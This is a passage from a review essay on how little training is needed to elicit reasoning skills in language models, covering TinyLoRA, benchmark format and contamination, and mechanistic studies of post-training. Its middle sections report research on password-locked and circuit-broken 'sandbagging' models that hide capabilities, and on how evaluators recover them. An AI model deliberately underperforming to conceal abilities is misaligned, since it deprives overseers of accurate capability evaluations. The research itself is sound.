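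The lower figure may be a slip, since the same table also lists exactly 76.0% for the untrained 3B model. Or the two experiments may have used different prompts or scoring rules. Morris and colleagues also report that Qwen3-8B reached about 82% with one trained parameter, around 5 points above its baseline. That implies another untrained score near 77%, which would fit if their GSM8K setup scores untrained models too low. However, they attribute the same graph to both models, so this may not be independent evidence.

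If both scores are right, the 12.2-point gap between them must come from how the researchers posed the questions and scored the answers, because the parameters are the same. As much as 12.2 of the 15 points could then come from the model learning to put its answer where the scoring program checks for it, or to finish within the length limit, leaving only about 3 points for better mathematics. The share due to format may be smaller, but Lyu's results on boxed answers make a large share plausible. The reward in these runs required an exact match with the correct answer, so it favored readable answers as well as correct ones.

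Whether supervised training appears to help also depends on the baseline. The supervised score of 83% is 7 points above the 76% baseline but about 5 points below the 88.2% baseline.

The harder benchmarks are better evidence of a real gain. A model that gets credit for 88.2% of school problems must usually write answers the grading program can read, so format alone would not easily explain the 10-point rise on MATH500. Some of the other gains rest on few problems. The model solved one of the 30 AIME24 problems before training and about five after. AIME24 and AMC23, which has 40 problems, together account for almost two-thirds of the average gain from training 13 parameters.

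### Why reinforcement learning needed fewer numbers

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to the information that each method gives the model. A demonstration contains the reasoning a problem requires, but also the writer's choice of words, order of steps and layout, and it doesn't mark which of these matter. Supervised fine-tuning therefore pushes the model to reproduce all of it, which is more than 13 parameters can store.

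In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and the only outside feedback is whether each one is right. This feedback provides at most one bit of information per attempt. If the model succeeds 76% of the time, it provides about 0.8 bits on average, or about 3.2 bits for four attempts at a problem. Details unrelated to success vary between attempts and their effects tend to cancel out, while training keeps reinforcing the features that make success more likely.

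This hypothesis is reasonable, but the comparison changed two things at once. The reinforcement learning runs used verdicts and trained on the model's own text, while the supervised runs used solutions from elsewhere. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised fine-tuning might behave differently on the model's own text.

A Stanford student project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, disputes the explanation that training needs more parameters when the feedback carries more information. It compared three increasingly dense kinds of feedback: a reward for the final answer, a reward for each step, and imitation of another model. A rank-1 adapter was enough for all three. But rank-1 adapters typically have many thousands of times more than 13 parameters, and Morris and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning also works well with a million or more. The project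 therefore doesn't test the explanation at the sizes where supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ.

### Few parameters, many attempts

Training 13 parameters took a great deal of computation. The GSM8K run made three passes through all 7,500 training problems, and the model wrote four solutions per problem in each pass. That makes 90,000 attempts, each up to 4,096 tokens long. The run on harder problems made three passes through 8,523 problems with eight attempts at each per pass, for a total of 204,552 attempts.

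The model uses all its billions of parameters to write every attempt, no matter how few parameters training adjusts. Small adapters save memory, storage and communication between machines, but they don't reduce the computation needed to write the attempts.

Searching for good settings required more training runs. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each adapter size and averaged over three random seeds. If they ran every rate with every seed, they did 21 runs with about 1.9 million attempts in total for each adapter size on GSM8K.

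The result contains very little information, though. The verdicts in one GSM8K run carry at most 90,000 bits, and the 13 trained parameters hold 208 bits. A program that rebuilds the trained model would also need a script to regenerate the random matrices, and that script would be much longer than the parameters.

### From a thousand examples to 29

Training on a small set of demonstrations, by contrast, uses few examples but often changes many parameters. LIMA used a thousand examples to train an assistant in 2023, and two projects in 2025 used about as many for reasoning. Morris and colleagues cite one of them, LIMO by Ye and colleagues, as evidence that a thousand examples can be enough. The other, s1 by Muennighoff and colleagues, provides 1,000 reasoning traces (written-out reasoning that leads to a solution) from a Google Gemini model.

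*HyperAdapt* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the s1 traces. A LoRA adapter with 1.05% as many parameters as the model reached 88.8% on GSM8K and 63.6% on MATH500. The paper's own method reached 89.0% and 64.0% with about a tenth as many trained parameters as the LoRA adapter. A rank-1 LoRA adapter of that smaller size scored substantially lower, so an adapter's design matters as well as its size.

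*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on only 29 traces written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The 32B model benefited, while the 7B and 1.5B models hardly did. To test whether this was simply because the 32B model had more parameters in which to store what the traces taught, the researchers trained only a rank-1 adapter on it. The adapter had about 10 million parameters, which is 0.03% of the 32B model's parameter count and less than 1% of the 1.5B model's, and the 32B model still improved substantially. The researchers suggest that general reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models.

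The 7B model may still have had capabilities to bring out. Morris and colleagues raised the average score of a model of the same family and size from 40.3 to 50.1 by training just 13 parameters with reinforcement learning. Perhaps a small model learns poorly from a much stronger model's traces but does better with reinforcement learning, which starts from solutions it can already write. The two studies used different amounts of training, so this comparison is only suggestive.

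A single example may sometimes be enough. Morris and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning succeeded with one training problem under certain settings. However, a model can attempt one problem many times and have each attempt graded, so "one example" means something quite different here than in supervised fine-tuning.

Raghavendra and colleagues object that mathematics scores keep rising with more examples, which counts against the claim that a thousand are enough to reach a model's best score. Scores also rise with more trained parameters. In the illustration above, a model that recovers 81% of the gap with 1,000 trained parameters could still gain the remaining 19%. Morris and colleagues saw scores keep rising, by smaller and smaller amounts, until adapters reached about 2 megabytes. The number of examples or parameters needed therefore depends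 heavily on whether one wants half of the gain or nearly all of it.

### Where small adapters fall short

Morris and colleagues limit their findings to mathematics, and results on other tasks are less encouraging. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) trained models to follow multi-step procedures in conversation. A rank-32 adapter scored 2.54 for task success, while full fine-tuning scored 4.11, even though the adapter had a lower average loss on held-out conversations (0.81 versus 0.89).

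The paper argues that the adapter's lower loss rules out insufficient training as the cause, and that the adapter fails to keep track of what happened earlier in a conversation. The loss figures only partly support the second point. On late turns, the adapter's loss rose from 0.92 to 0.97 while full fine-tuning's loss fell from 2.01 to 1.00, so the adapter's was still slightly lower. The figures do show that a model can predict the wording of a procedure better and carry it out worse, much as the small models did with the 29 traces.

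Small models also seem to need larger adapters. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti used reinforcement learning to train models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on one graphics processor in less than 24 hours. Rank-8 adapters consistently failed. This agrees with the TinyLoRA experiments, in which the smallest updates improved only the larger models.

### When cheap learning is still learning

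A model may need only a few examples to learn a skill it didn't already have. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) tested this by pretraining 12 models, with 20 to 300 million parameters, without documents on astronomy, documents on the programming language Rust or documents in Chinese, and later supplying the missing material. Eleven of the models closed half of the accuracy gap with 1.9% to 7.5% of the subject-specific tokens needed when training starts from random parameters. Models that have learned a lot in general can evidently learn a new subject from relatively little data on it.

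In an experiment with 7-billion-parameter models, researchers left all the text in place but did not train the models to predict the words that state a country's capital. They then restored this training at six points in two separate runs. At the last point, the models reached the target level with 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens needed when starting from random parameters. But at the three earliest points, neither model reached it.

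The researchers also tried shuffled pairs, in which each country has the wrong capital. A model with random parameters needed only 1.3 times as many tokens to learn these as to learn the true pairs, but the model from the last point in training needed 12 times as many. General training must have already taught the model something that linked countries to their real capitals, because if it had only made the model a faster learner, the model should have learned both kinds of pair about equally fast. So the facts were already partly learned, and a low example count alone can't show how much.

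A small percentage of a network's parameters can also be enough to learn a new task. Hazan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Little Rank Goes a Long Way*, trained adapters on networks whose other parameters were random and fixed. On nine benchmarks, the adapters recovered 96% to 100% of the performance of full training with 0.5% to 40% of the parameters. A random network has no existing skills to unlock, so the adapters must have learned the tasks. Even 0.5% of a network with 900 million parameters is 4.5 million numbers, which leaves plenty of room for learning. This is a good reason to distrust claims that a model already had a capability because training changed "less than 1% of the parameters". It is a weak objection to the TinyLoRA result, because 26 bytes are far too few to hold a method for solving word problems.

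### Had the Qwen models seen the problems?

Those 26 bytes could still be bringing out something narrower than mathematical reasoning. If a model's pretraining data included the test problems, a slight adjustment might be enough to make it recall the solutions. Morris and colleagues themselves note, citing Wu and colleagues (2025), that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar examples.

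The comparison with Meta's Llama 3 gives some support to the worry. Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. With 13 trained parameters, Qwen3-8B reached 94.7% on GSM8K. Llama barely improved with fewer than five, and reached 85% with about 500 (1 kilobyte).

Exposure to the test problems would explain this difference, but so would a larger share of mathematics in Qwen's pretraining. Morris and colleagues also mention differences in architecture. The Llama result shows that the effect is not limited to Qwen, since a kilobyte is still far too little to teach a model arithmetic. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' half-kilobyte program for Olmo 3 suggests the same for a third family. Neither result rules out exposure, because GSM8K dates from 2021 and its problems could be in the training data of all three model families.

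The harder benchmarks do not resolve the question either, because Qwen2.5's training data could also have included the AIME24 problems. Those problems appeared early in 2024, and Alibaba released Qwen2.5 that September. A more reliable test would use problems written after a model's release, or change the numbers in old ones, as Harding and Sharadin did.

A model that practiced on thousands of school word problems in pretraining can really solve such problems, which is different from having memorized the test. Bringing out that ability by training 13 parameters therefore counts fully as elicitation. But it is only weak evidence of how few examples or parameters would bring out a skill that pretraining covered thinly.

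## Does light training work when the hidden skill is known to be there?

Training 13 parameters improved a Qwen model's mathematics scores, but nobody knew how much mathematics the model could already do, so nobody could tell how much of that ability the training failed to unlock. Comparing the result with full fine-tuning may not settle this, because full fine-tuning may teach new skills as well as elicit existing ones. When a method fails to elicit a skill, the model may lack that skill.

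Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid skills in models, so they knew the skills were there. Their password-locked models perform well only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. The score with the password shows how much skill the lock hides, so researchers can measure how much of it each training method recovers without the password.

### How the lock works

The researchers started with a strong model and a much weaker one that could at least attempt the same task. They then trained a copy of the strong model to give the strong model's answer when the prompt contained a password and the weak model's answer otherwise. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Four-fifths of the examples with weak answers contained some other phrase instead, presumably so that the model would learn to respond to this exact sentence and not to any odd addition.

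The score with the password can then replace the score after full fine-tuning in the calculation of gap recovered.

### Results on four tasks

| Task | Problems | Model with the hidden skill | Demonstrations needed | Reached the score with the password? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | often one | nearly |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | DeepSeek-7B-Math | often one | nearly |
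| Explaining the error in a faulty program | 3,726 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | few | no |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | a few hundred | nearly |

On the three tasks with long answers, training on 512 demonstrations was not much better than training on four. But in the one-demonstration runs, the model trained on the same text hundreds of times. Greenblatt and colleagues tried 256, 512 and 1,024 passes and kept whichever gave the best average test score, which probably inflates the results slightly.

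When critiquing faulty code, the locked model scored well below its score with the password, however many reference critiques the researchers trained it on. Training on the strong model's own critiques brought it very close to that score, so the skill was still there. The strong model had learned to write critiques partly through reinforcement learning, and the locked model probably couldn't imitate the reference critiques well. A method can therefore fall short even with good demonstrations if they don't suit the model.

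### Poor demonstrations

The researchers also trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often gets the problems wrong. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B, probably because all its errors were hard to imitate. But they often scored far below their own score with the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap.

Even training the locked model on the weak model's answers, which it was already imitating, slightly raised its score on two of the four tasks. Those answers could hardly have taught it the missing skill, so further training seems able to partly break a lock just by disturbing it. Greenblatt and colleagues estimate that this effect explains only a small fraction of the gains from good demonstrations.

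### From one kind of problem to another

An evaluator may have good demonstrations for only some of the problems that matter. To see how much this limits elicitation, the researchers trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from one area and tested them on the others. In mathematics, demonstrations from one branch or one level of difficulty worked as well as a mixture. A model with locks on both programming and mathematics improved at both after training on either one. Transfer between subjects on MMLU was less consistent.

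Much of this transfer remained when each area had its own password, so the model could not have been relying on one switch for all areas. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the difference between right and wrong answers in general is more salient to a model than the same difference within a single area, such as biology. However, the locks with separate passwords were worse from the start, especially when the areas were hard to tell apart.

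### When answers can only be graded

Reinforcement learning is an option when nobody can write good demonstrations but somebody can recognize a correct answer. In one version, called expert iteration, the locked model made 640 attempts per round, and the researchers trained it on the best 64, for a total of 32,000 attempts over 50 rounds. In another version, the model attempted each of 1,100 problems twice per round, and training favored the better attempt whenever the two received different grades. Twelve rounds took 26,400 attempts.

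Both methods recovered most of the hidden skill in writing and criticising programs. They did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at mathematics, because it produced so few correct attempts to reinforce. When the locked model imitated a source of random tokens, it produced almost none.

A little fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations often helped reinforcement learning reach a high score sooner. Such demonstrations can therefore help get a model to make real attempts, even if imitating them alone doesn't bring out the whole skill.

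### A more resistant lock

Ordinary password-locking trains only the model's answers. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) added a second stage called circuit-breaking, which also changes the computation inside the model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) recreates these two-stage locks in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Without the password, a band of middle layers pushes the model's internal representation of the text away from what it was before circuit-breaking.

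Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning with three interventions that don't change the model's parameters: putting solved examples in the prompt, prefilling the opening words of the answer, and activation steering, which alters the model's internal values as it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting techniques recovered the hidden skill from both kinds of locked model, while steering failed. On programming, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model. This may be because a few words in the prompt can determine which letter the model picks, whereas writing a program requires the skill on every line.

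In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) ran their own comparison on Mistral versions of these two kinds of model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last row is their method, which trains only a small number of parameters in selected attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens.

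| Method | Password lock, base model | Password lock, post-trained model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

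These results complicate the advice from Hofstätter and colleagues that evaluators should use fine-tuning where possible. On the ordinary password locks, a prefilled phrase clearly beat both standard forms of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have done worse because it used too few demonstrations. Niyigaba and colleagues used four in their main experiment on other models. If they used as few here, the result fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning needs hundreds for multiple-choice questions. Full fine-tuning also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points on the password-locked base model.

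The post-trained circuit-broken model scored at most 39.2% with any method, and 25% to 28% with prompting, about what guessing among four options would give. Each of the other three models scored above 50% with at least one method. The paper doesn't report scores with the password, so we can't tell what share of the hidden skill any of these methods recovered.

### Larger and newer models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, repeated the one-demonstration experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times the size of the models in the original study. They built two locked models. Cedar imitated an 8-billion-parameter model on a broad range of tasks, while Oak did so only on computer-security challenges that involve tools. Training on one correct demonstration of the task fully recovered the hidden performance in both models, and Cedar scored higher than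 it did with its password.

In Oak's case, the password raised the score on the security challenges by 13 percentage points, but one demonstration raised it by about 35. The score with the password measures what the lock hides, but it is not a true ceiling, because a demonstration can also bring out skill that the model did not show before it was locked, or teach it something new. Models without any lock improved too, one of them by 10 points on difficult science questions. Scores rose most on tic-tac-toe, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

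The two models differed sharply in how much demonstrations of one task helped on another. One worked answer to a science question raised Cedar's score on the security challenges by 17 points, while demonstrations of other tasks barely changed Oak's. Oak wasn't underperforming on those other tasks, so a correct answer to one of them matched what it was already doing, which probably explains the small effect. Greenblatt and colleagues did find transfer between areas with separate passwords, but the model in their experiments underperformed in every area, so every demonstration contradicted its behavior.

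Prompting was unreliable on these models, and Cedar gained less from it than some models with no hidden skill. Training the models not to refuse requests also failed, though it had worked on locked models in earlier studies. Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training data much closer to the test.

The most recent replication, *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), tested Qwen-3.6-35B, a 2026 model, on finding security flaws in computer code. The model found 71.2% of the hard flaws before it was given a password lock and reported only 0.7% afterward. Two training steps on answers from a much smaller model raised the locked model's rate to 61.4%, recovering 86% of the loss. The smaller model finds only about 8% of such flaws itself, so its answers can't have taught the locked model to find most of them.

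This is a much better result from poor demonstrations than Greenblatt and colleagues obtained. Perhaps two steps are enough to unlock the model but too few for it to learn its teacher's mistakes. However, Greenblatt and colleagues looked for a temporary peak of this kind during training and found only a small one, on a single task. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with another of the new results, in which the same two steps cut the original, unlocked model's score from 71.2% to 23.5%. Brief training can evidently also suppress a skill, and it is unclear what protected the locked model from that damage.

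The outcome also depends on how the skill was hidden. Finke and colleagues trained another version to resist elicitation, and the same two steps brought it to only 7.8%.

### Are artificial locks too easy to open?

The main objection to all these experiments is that a skill someone has just hidden may be unusually easy to find. The lock can be a simple rule that checks for a phrase and chooses between two ready-made ways of answering. Locking also trains the model to give good answers to the same kind of problem in the same format, whereas a skill learned from scattered pretraining text may never have been connected to the task. For this reason, Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about ordinary failures of elicitation than about deliberate hiding. Even for deliberate hiding, Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that reasons about how to hide its abilities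 might adapt to attempts to bring them out.

Part of the objection is that fine-tuning may change a model's behaviour only superficially, so that more fine-tuning easily reverses the change. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by training small models, with 18 million parameters, that had the lock from the start. The models learned to apply a sequence of simple functions to four digits. All 32 functions worked correctly in training examples with the password, but half left the digits unchanged in examples without it. Models trained this way needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that learned the functions first and acquired the lock later.

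The timing of the lock matters, and the main experiments probably understate how many demonstrations a more deeply hidden skill would need. But the number was still small, and every model was eventually unlocked. This is a reasonable reply to the worry about a thin layer, but the task is a toy, and these models, like the others, had practised the hidden skill in exactly the format of the test.

Another experiment from the same study comes closer to testing a skill with no link to the task. The language and notation of the problem served as the password. The model learned to answer mathematics problems well in English with standard mathematical notation, and badly in Spanish with a plain-text notation. It never saw a good answer in the Spanish format while the researchers were locking it. A few such answers were then enough for it to solve problems in that format, about as few as an ordinary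 lock required. The model had to apply an existing skill in a setting where it had only ever done badly, but this was a fairly small transfer, because the mathematics was the same in both languages and the model already knew what kind of answer the problems called for.

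## What changes inside the model?

Training on a few good answers in Spanish was enough to unlock the last of these models, but we can't tell from its answers what that training changed inside it. Light training may leave the model's existing procedure for solving the problem as it was, and change when the procedure runs or what happens to its result. Or it may build new mechanisms, so that the model can carry out steps it previously had no mechanism for.

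If post-training only directs a model to use a procedure it already has, researchers should find traces of that procedure inside the model while its answers are still bad. They should also be able to trigger the procedure without training, by altering the model's internal values, and to reverse the training's effect by undoing a small part of it. If post-training builds the skill, there should be no procedure to trigger beforehand, and the trained model should depend on components that did not do this work earlier.

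### Counting letters under a wrapper

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested these predictions on small models whose procedures they knew. They built some with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into a model's parameters, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. The main task was to count how often a given letter occurs in a string.

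In the most revealing version, a grammar model learned to count the letter a and almost never had to count b. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could therefore get the right answer by learning to count b or by counting a and adding one. After fine-tuning, it did well on strings with this pattern and badly on strings without it, and its accuracy at counting a collapsed. Judged only by its outputs, the model seemed to have lost the ability to count a and only partly learned to count b.

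The researchers then looked inside the model with probes and pruning. A probe is a simple formula that predicts some quantity from the model's internal values at one layer. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, probes could still predict the number of a's, much as they could in the original model. Pruning means deleting parts of the network. When the researchers deleted the 5 to 15 neurons that most interfered with counting a's, the model regained that skill and got worse at counting b's. Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for a small, local addition like this that leaves the original procedure intact.

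Either result alone would leave some doubt, because a probe can detect information that the model no longer uses, and searching for neurons to delete is a little like training. But deleting a dozen neurons can hardly create a counting procedure, so the procedure must have survived.

Further training also revived the old skill. The model relearned to count a in about 3,000 steps, while a control model that had learned to count b but never a took 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. This difference is fairly modest. Revival was much faster, at 100 to 1,000 steps, when pretraining had included plenty of training on counting b. The model then relied less on the shortcut, and fine-tuning disturbed the old skill less.

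In the same study, the model did learn a new procedure, counting b's, when it was trained with a higher learning rate and enough strings that broke the pattern. The higher rate could also damage the old procedure, and the probes then recovered the number of a's less accurately.

In a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned small story-writing models to avoid plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. At the start of this training, one of these models and a control that had never been trained on twists both wrote them in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model wrote twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories.

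### Skills that a prompt can't reach yet

Jain and colleagues hid a skill that a model already had, while Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, tracked a skill as it formed. They trained image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, and repeatedly tested whether the models could draw a small blue circle, which was not in the training pictures.

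With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. The researchers also tried directly adding the internal values associated with "blue" or "small", and giving the model an exaggerated color value in the prompt. Both methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps. Neither worked earlier, which suggests that the interventions did not supply the skill.

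To find out what the later training steps added, the researchers put the prompt-processing part of a finished model into earlier versions of the same model. The earlier versions could then draw the small blue circle, starting from about the same point in training at which the other interventions began to work. So the model first learned to combine size and color, and only later learned to connect the prompt to that ability. With photographs of faces, one model did not learn to produce women with hats from an ordinary prompt within 2 million training steps, although changing its internal values produced them from about step 500,000.

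These models draw pictures, and the hidden skill was only a new combination of two familiar properties. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in language models. They recorded how a model's internal values differ between prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning and prompts that ask only for the final answer. They then converted this difference to fit a second model and added it to that model's internal values as it ran. They changed no parameters and used no correct answers.

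Google's 9-billion-parameter gemma-2 scored 3.0% on GSM8K when asked only for final answers. Applying the difference taken from the 2-billion-parameter version raised its score to 60.1%, close to the 66.6% it reached with a step-by-step prompt. The small model is unlikely to have supplied the mathematical ability, since it scored only 13.3% with a step-by-step prompt itself. Applying the large model's difference to the small model raised its score only from 5.8% to 9.5%. The intervention thus helped much more in the model whose reasoning a prompt could also bring out.

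### How few token choices change

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared three base models with four versions of them trained with reinforcement learning. They had the base models solve mathematics problems and checked, at every token, which token the trained version would have preferred. Each trained version disagreed with its base model at only about 1% to 4% of positions. Where they disagreed, the trained version's choice was on average about the base model's second choice. It fell outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12% of positions.

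Disagreements between the base and trained models occurred mostly where the base model spread its probability over several tokens. Akgül and colleagues therefore describe reinforcement learning as "sparse policy selection", meaning that training selects, at a small number of points, among continuations that were already likely under the base model.

They also replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed, and this reproduced the trained model's score exactly. That result was guaranteed because the software always picked the most probable token, so correcting every disagreement reproduced the trained model's text word for word. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, reports a more informative test that limited the number of replacements. The base model's accuracy rose as the team inserted more of the trained model's tokens. When the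 team instead put a similarly small share of the base model's choices into the trained model's solutions, accuracy fell to the base model's level.

A few changed tokens can still account for a large difference in skill. Two chess players may choose the same move in most positions but differ greatly in strength because of their moves in the others. In a 1,000-token solution, 3% is 30 tokens, and choosing each from five candidates can carry about 70 bits of information. The answer to an AIME problem, a whole number from 0 to 999, takes only about 10 bits. The trained model's tokens might therefore convey part of the solution, as the stronger model's answers did in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*.

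The amount of change also depends on the training method. For a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, *Sparse but Critical* found that token probabilities barely changed at more than 98% of positions after one form of reinforcement learning, but at just over 83% after a less restrictive form. The less restrictive form sometimes overturned the base model's high-confidence choices, so training doesn't always choose between close alternatives. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions than either form.

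### A small copy and a cheap substitute

Akgül and colleagues next tested how large an adapter must be to reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning (RL). They trained LoRA adapters for the base models to imitate the RL-trained models' token probabilities on 100 problems. Adapters with 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the base model matched the RL-trained models on GSM8K and MATH500.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the adapters learned from models that had already been through the expensive training, not only from the 100 problems. Also, 0.27% of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 19 million parameters, more than a million times the 13 in the TinyLoRA experiment.

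Their other method, ReasonMaxxer, needs no model trained with reinforcement learning. The base model attempts 150 problems 20 times each, and the researchers keep 50 problems that it solves on some attempts but not others. They then train an adapter to favor choices that led to correct answers over those that led to wrong ones, but only where the base model was uncertain. Marking the 3,000 attempts right or wrong provides at most 3,000 bits of information, less than half a kilobyte. For Qwen2.5-7B, the method cost about $5 and raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 35.1% to 47.2%. A gain of this size from so little feedback is better evidence of latent ability than the imitation experiment.

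The claim that ReasonMaxxer matches full reinforcement learning is less secure. Akgül and colleagues report that Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, a public model trained with reinforcement learning, scores 64.6% on MATH500, barely above the 63.6% they report for ReasonMaxxer on the same base model. But *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.8% for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B on that benchmark. The two teams' scores for the base model are much closer, at 54.8% and 61.1%. The prompts, length limits or grading must have differed in some way that affected the trained model's score far more than the base model's. ReasonMaxxer may look competitive at this size only because Akgül and colleagues' score for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B was unusually low.

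### Steering a base model towards reasoning

Venhoff and colleagues tested whether a base model could reason as well as its trained version if something else decided which kind of reasoning step to take and when. They built a hybrid in three stages.

1. They sorted the sentences in the trained model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories according to its internal values. The categories correspond to kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
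2. For each category, they looked for a direction in the base model's internal values that makes it produce that kind of step. They trained these directions on the trained model's token choices.
3. The base model then wrote new solutions. Wherever its next token differed from the trained model's, the trained model's internal state determined the category, and software pushed the base model in the corresponding direction.

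Steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens recovered about 76% of the gap across three mathematics benchmarks for four models trained with reinforcement learning. For models fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions, Venhoff and colleagues report 11%. The four such models in their table average about 8%, but the 11% figure is consistent with also counting QwQ-32B, which went through both kinds of training. The table here shows some of the MATH500 results.

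| Base model | Training of the other model | Base score | Hybrid score | Trained score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Supervised fine-tuning | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
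| Qwen2.5-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while imitating another model's solutions teaches it new kinds. Their control experiments support the first claim. Choosing the category at random reduced the recovery to between 20% and 28%, and pushing in random directions made the base model worse. Broad categories also convey little about the answer to a particular problem, so this evidence is stronger than the evidence from replacing tokens.

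Still, the hybrid uses the trained model at every token, so the base model isn't reasoning unaided. The small models, which had less to gain, also raise the 76% average considerably. On MATH500 and a similar set of held-out problems, the 7B and 32B models recovered only 49% to 60%. The remainder could be new skill, or existing skill that a handful of directions is too crude to bring out. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge the same uncertainty about the low figures for supervised fine-tuning.

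*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) looked for the internal direction associated with backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. The directions in a base model and a reasoning model had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. But pushing a model's activations along either direction made only the reasoning model backtrack. The base model already had something like the concept of backtracking, and fine-tuning gave it a new use.

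*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports a similar finding outside mathematics. The confidence Llama-3.1-8B stated in its answers already tracked its internal uncertainty to some extent before any training for that purpose. Fine-tuning the model to decide whether to answer a question or hand it over also improved its confidence reports, although the training contained none. Both tasks seem to have drawn on an uncertainty signal the model already had.

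### Attention heads that appear in post-training

The most direct evidence that post-training builds something new comes from *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025). The paper identifies the attention heads that contributed most to a model's output before and after post-training. It calls a head emergent if it is among these top contributors only after post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model produced many emergent attention heads. About half appeared within the first 100 steps, and most lasted to the end of training. When the researchers switched off about ten of them, scores fell sharply on every benchmark, often to near zero. Reinforcement learning produced fewer emergent heads, which appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell. This is consistent with Venhoff and colleagues' claim that supervised fine-tuning changes more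 of the model's internal mechanisms than reinforcement learning does.

However, the network has the same heads before and after training, and a head counts as emergent when its measured contribution becomes large enough. It may have learned a new operation, or it may be doing the same thing as before with more effect on the output. The researchers also traced each model on openings in its own style, such as "To determine the molecular…" for the untrained model and "Okay, so I have this problem" for the reasoning model. Some of the emergent heads may have more to do with that difference in style than with reasoning.

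Removing attention heads gave mixed results in two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing emergent heads reduced the AIME24 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem in 30, and the AIME25 score from 26.6% to 16.6%. But removing heads associated with trivia questions reduced both scores to zero, so a drop in the mathematics score doesn't show that a head specializes in reasoning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing emergent heads raised the AIME24 score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

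The researchers also took attention heads that had emerged during reinforcement learning on GSM8K and changed their strength in the untrained model. Strengthening these heads by 30% raised the model's score on the MATH benchmark from 56% to 60%, but halving their strength raised it to 63%, so the result doesn't clearly show that the heads were already useful. Together, the experiments show that post-training changes which components matter, especially when a model imitates worked solutions, but they don't establish that those components do something new.

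### Why a small change can still add a skill

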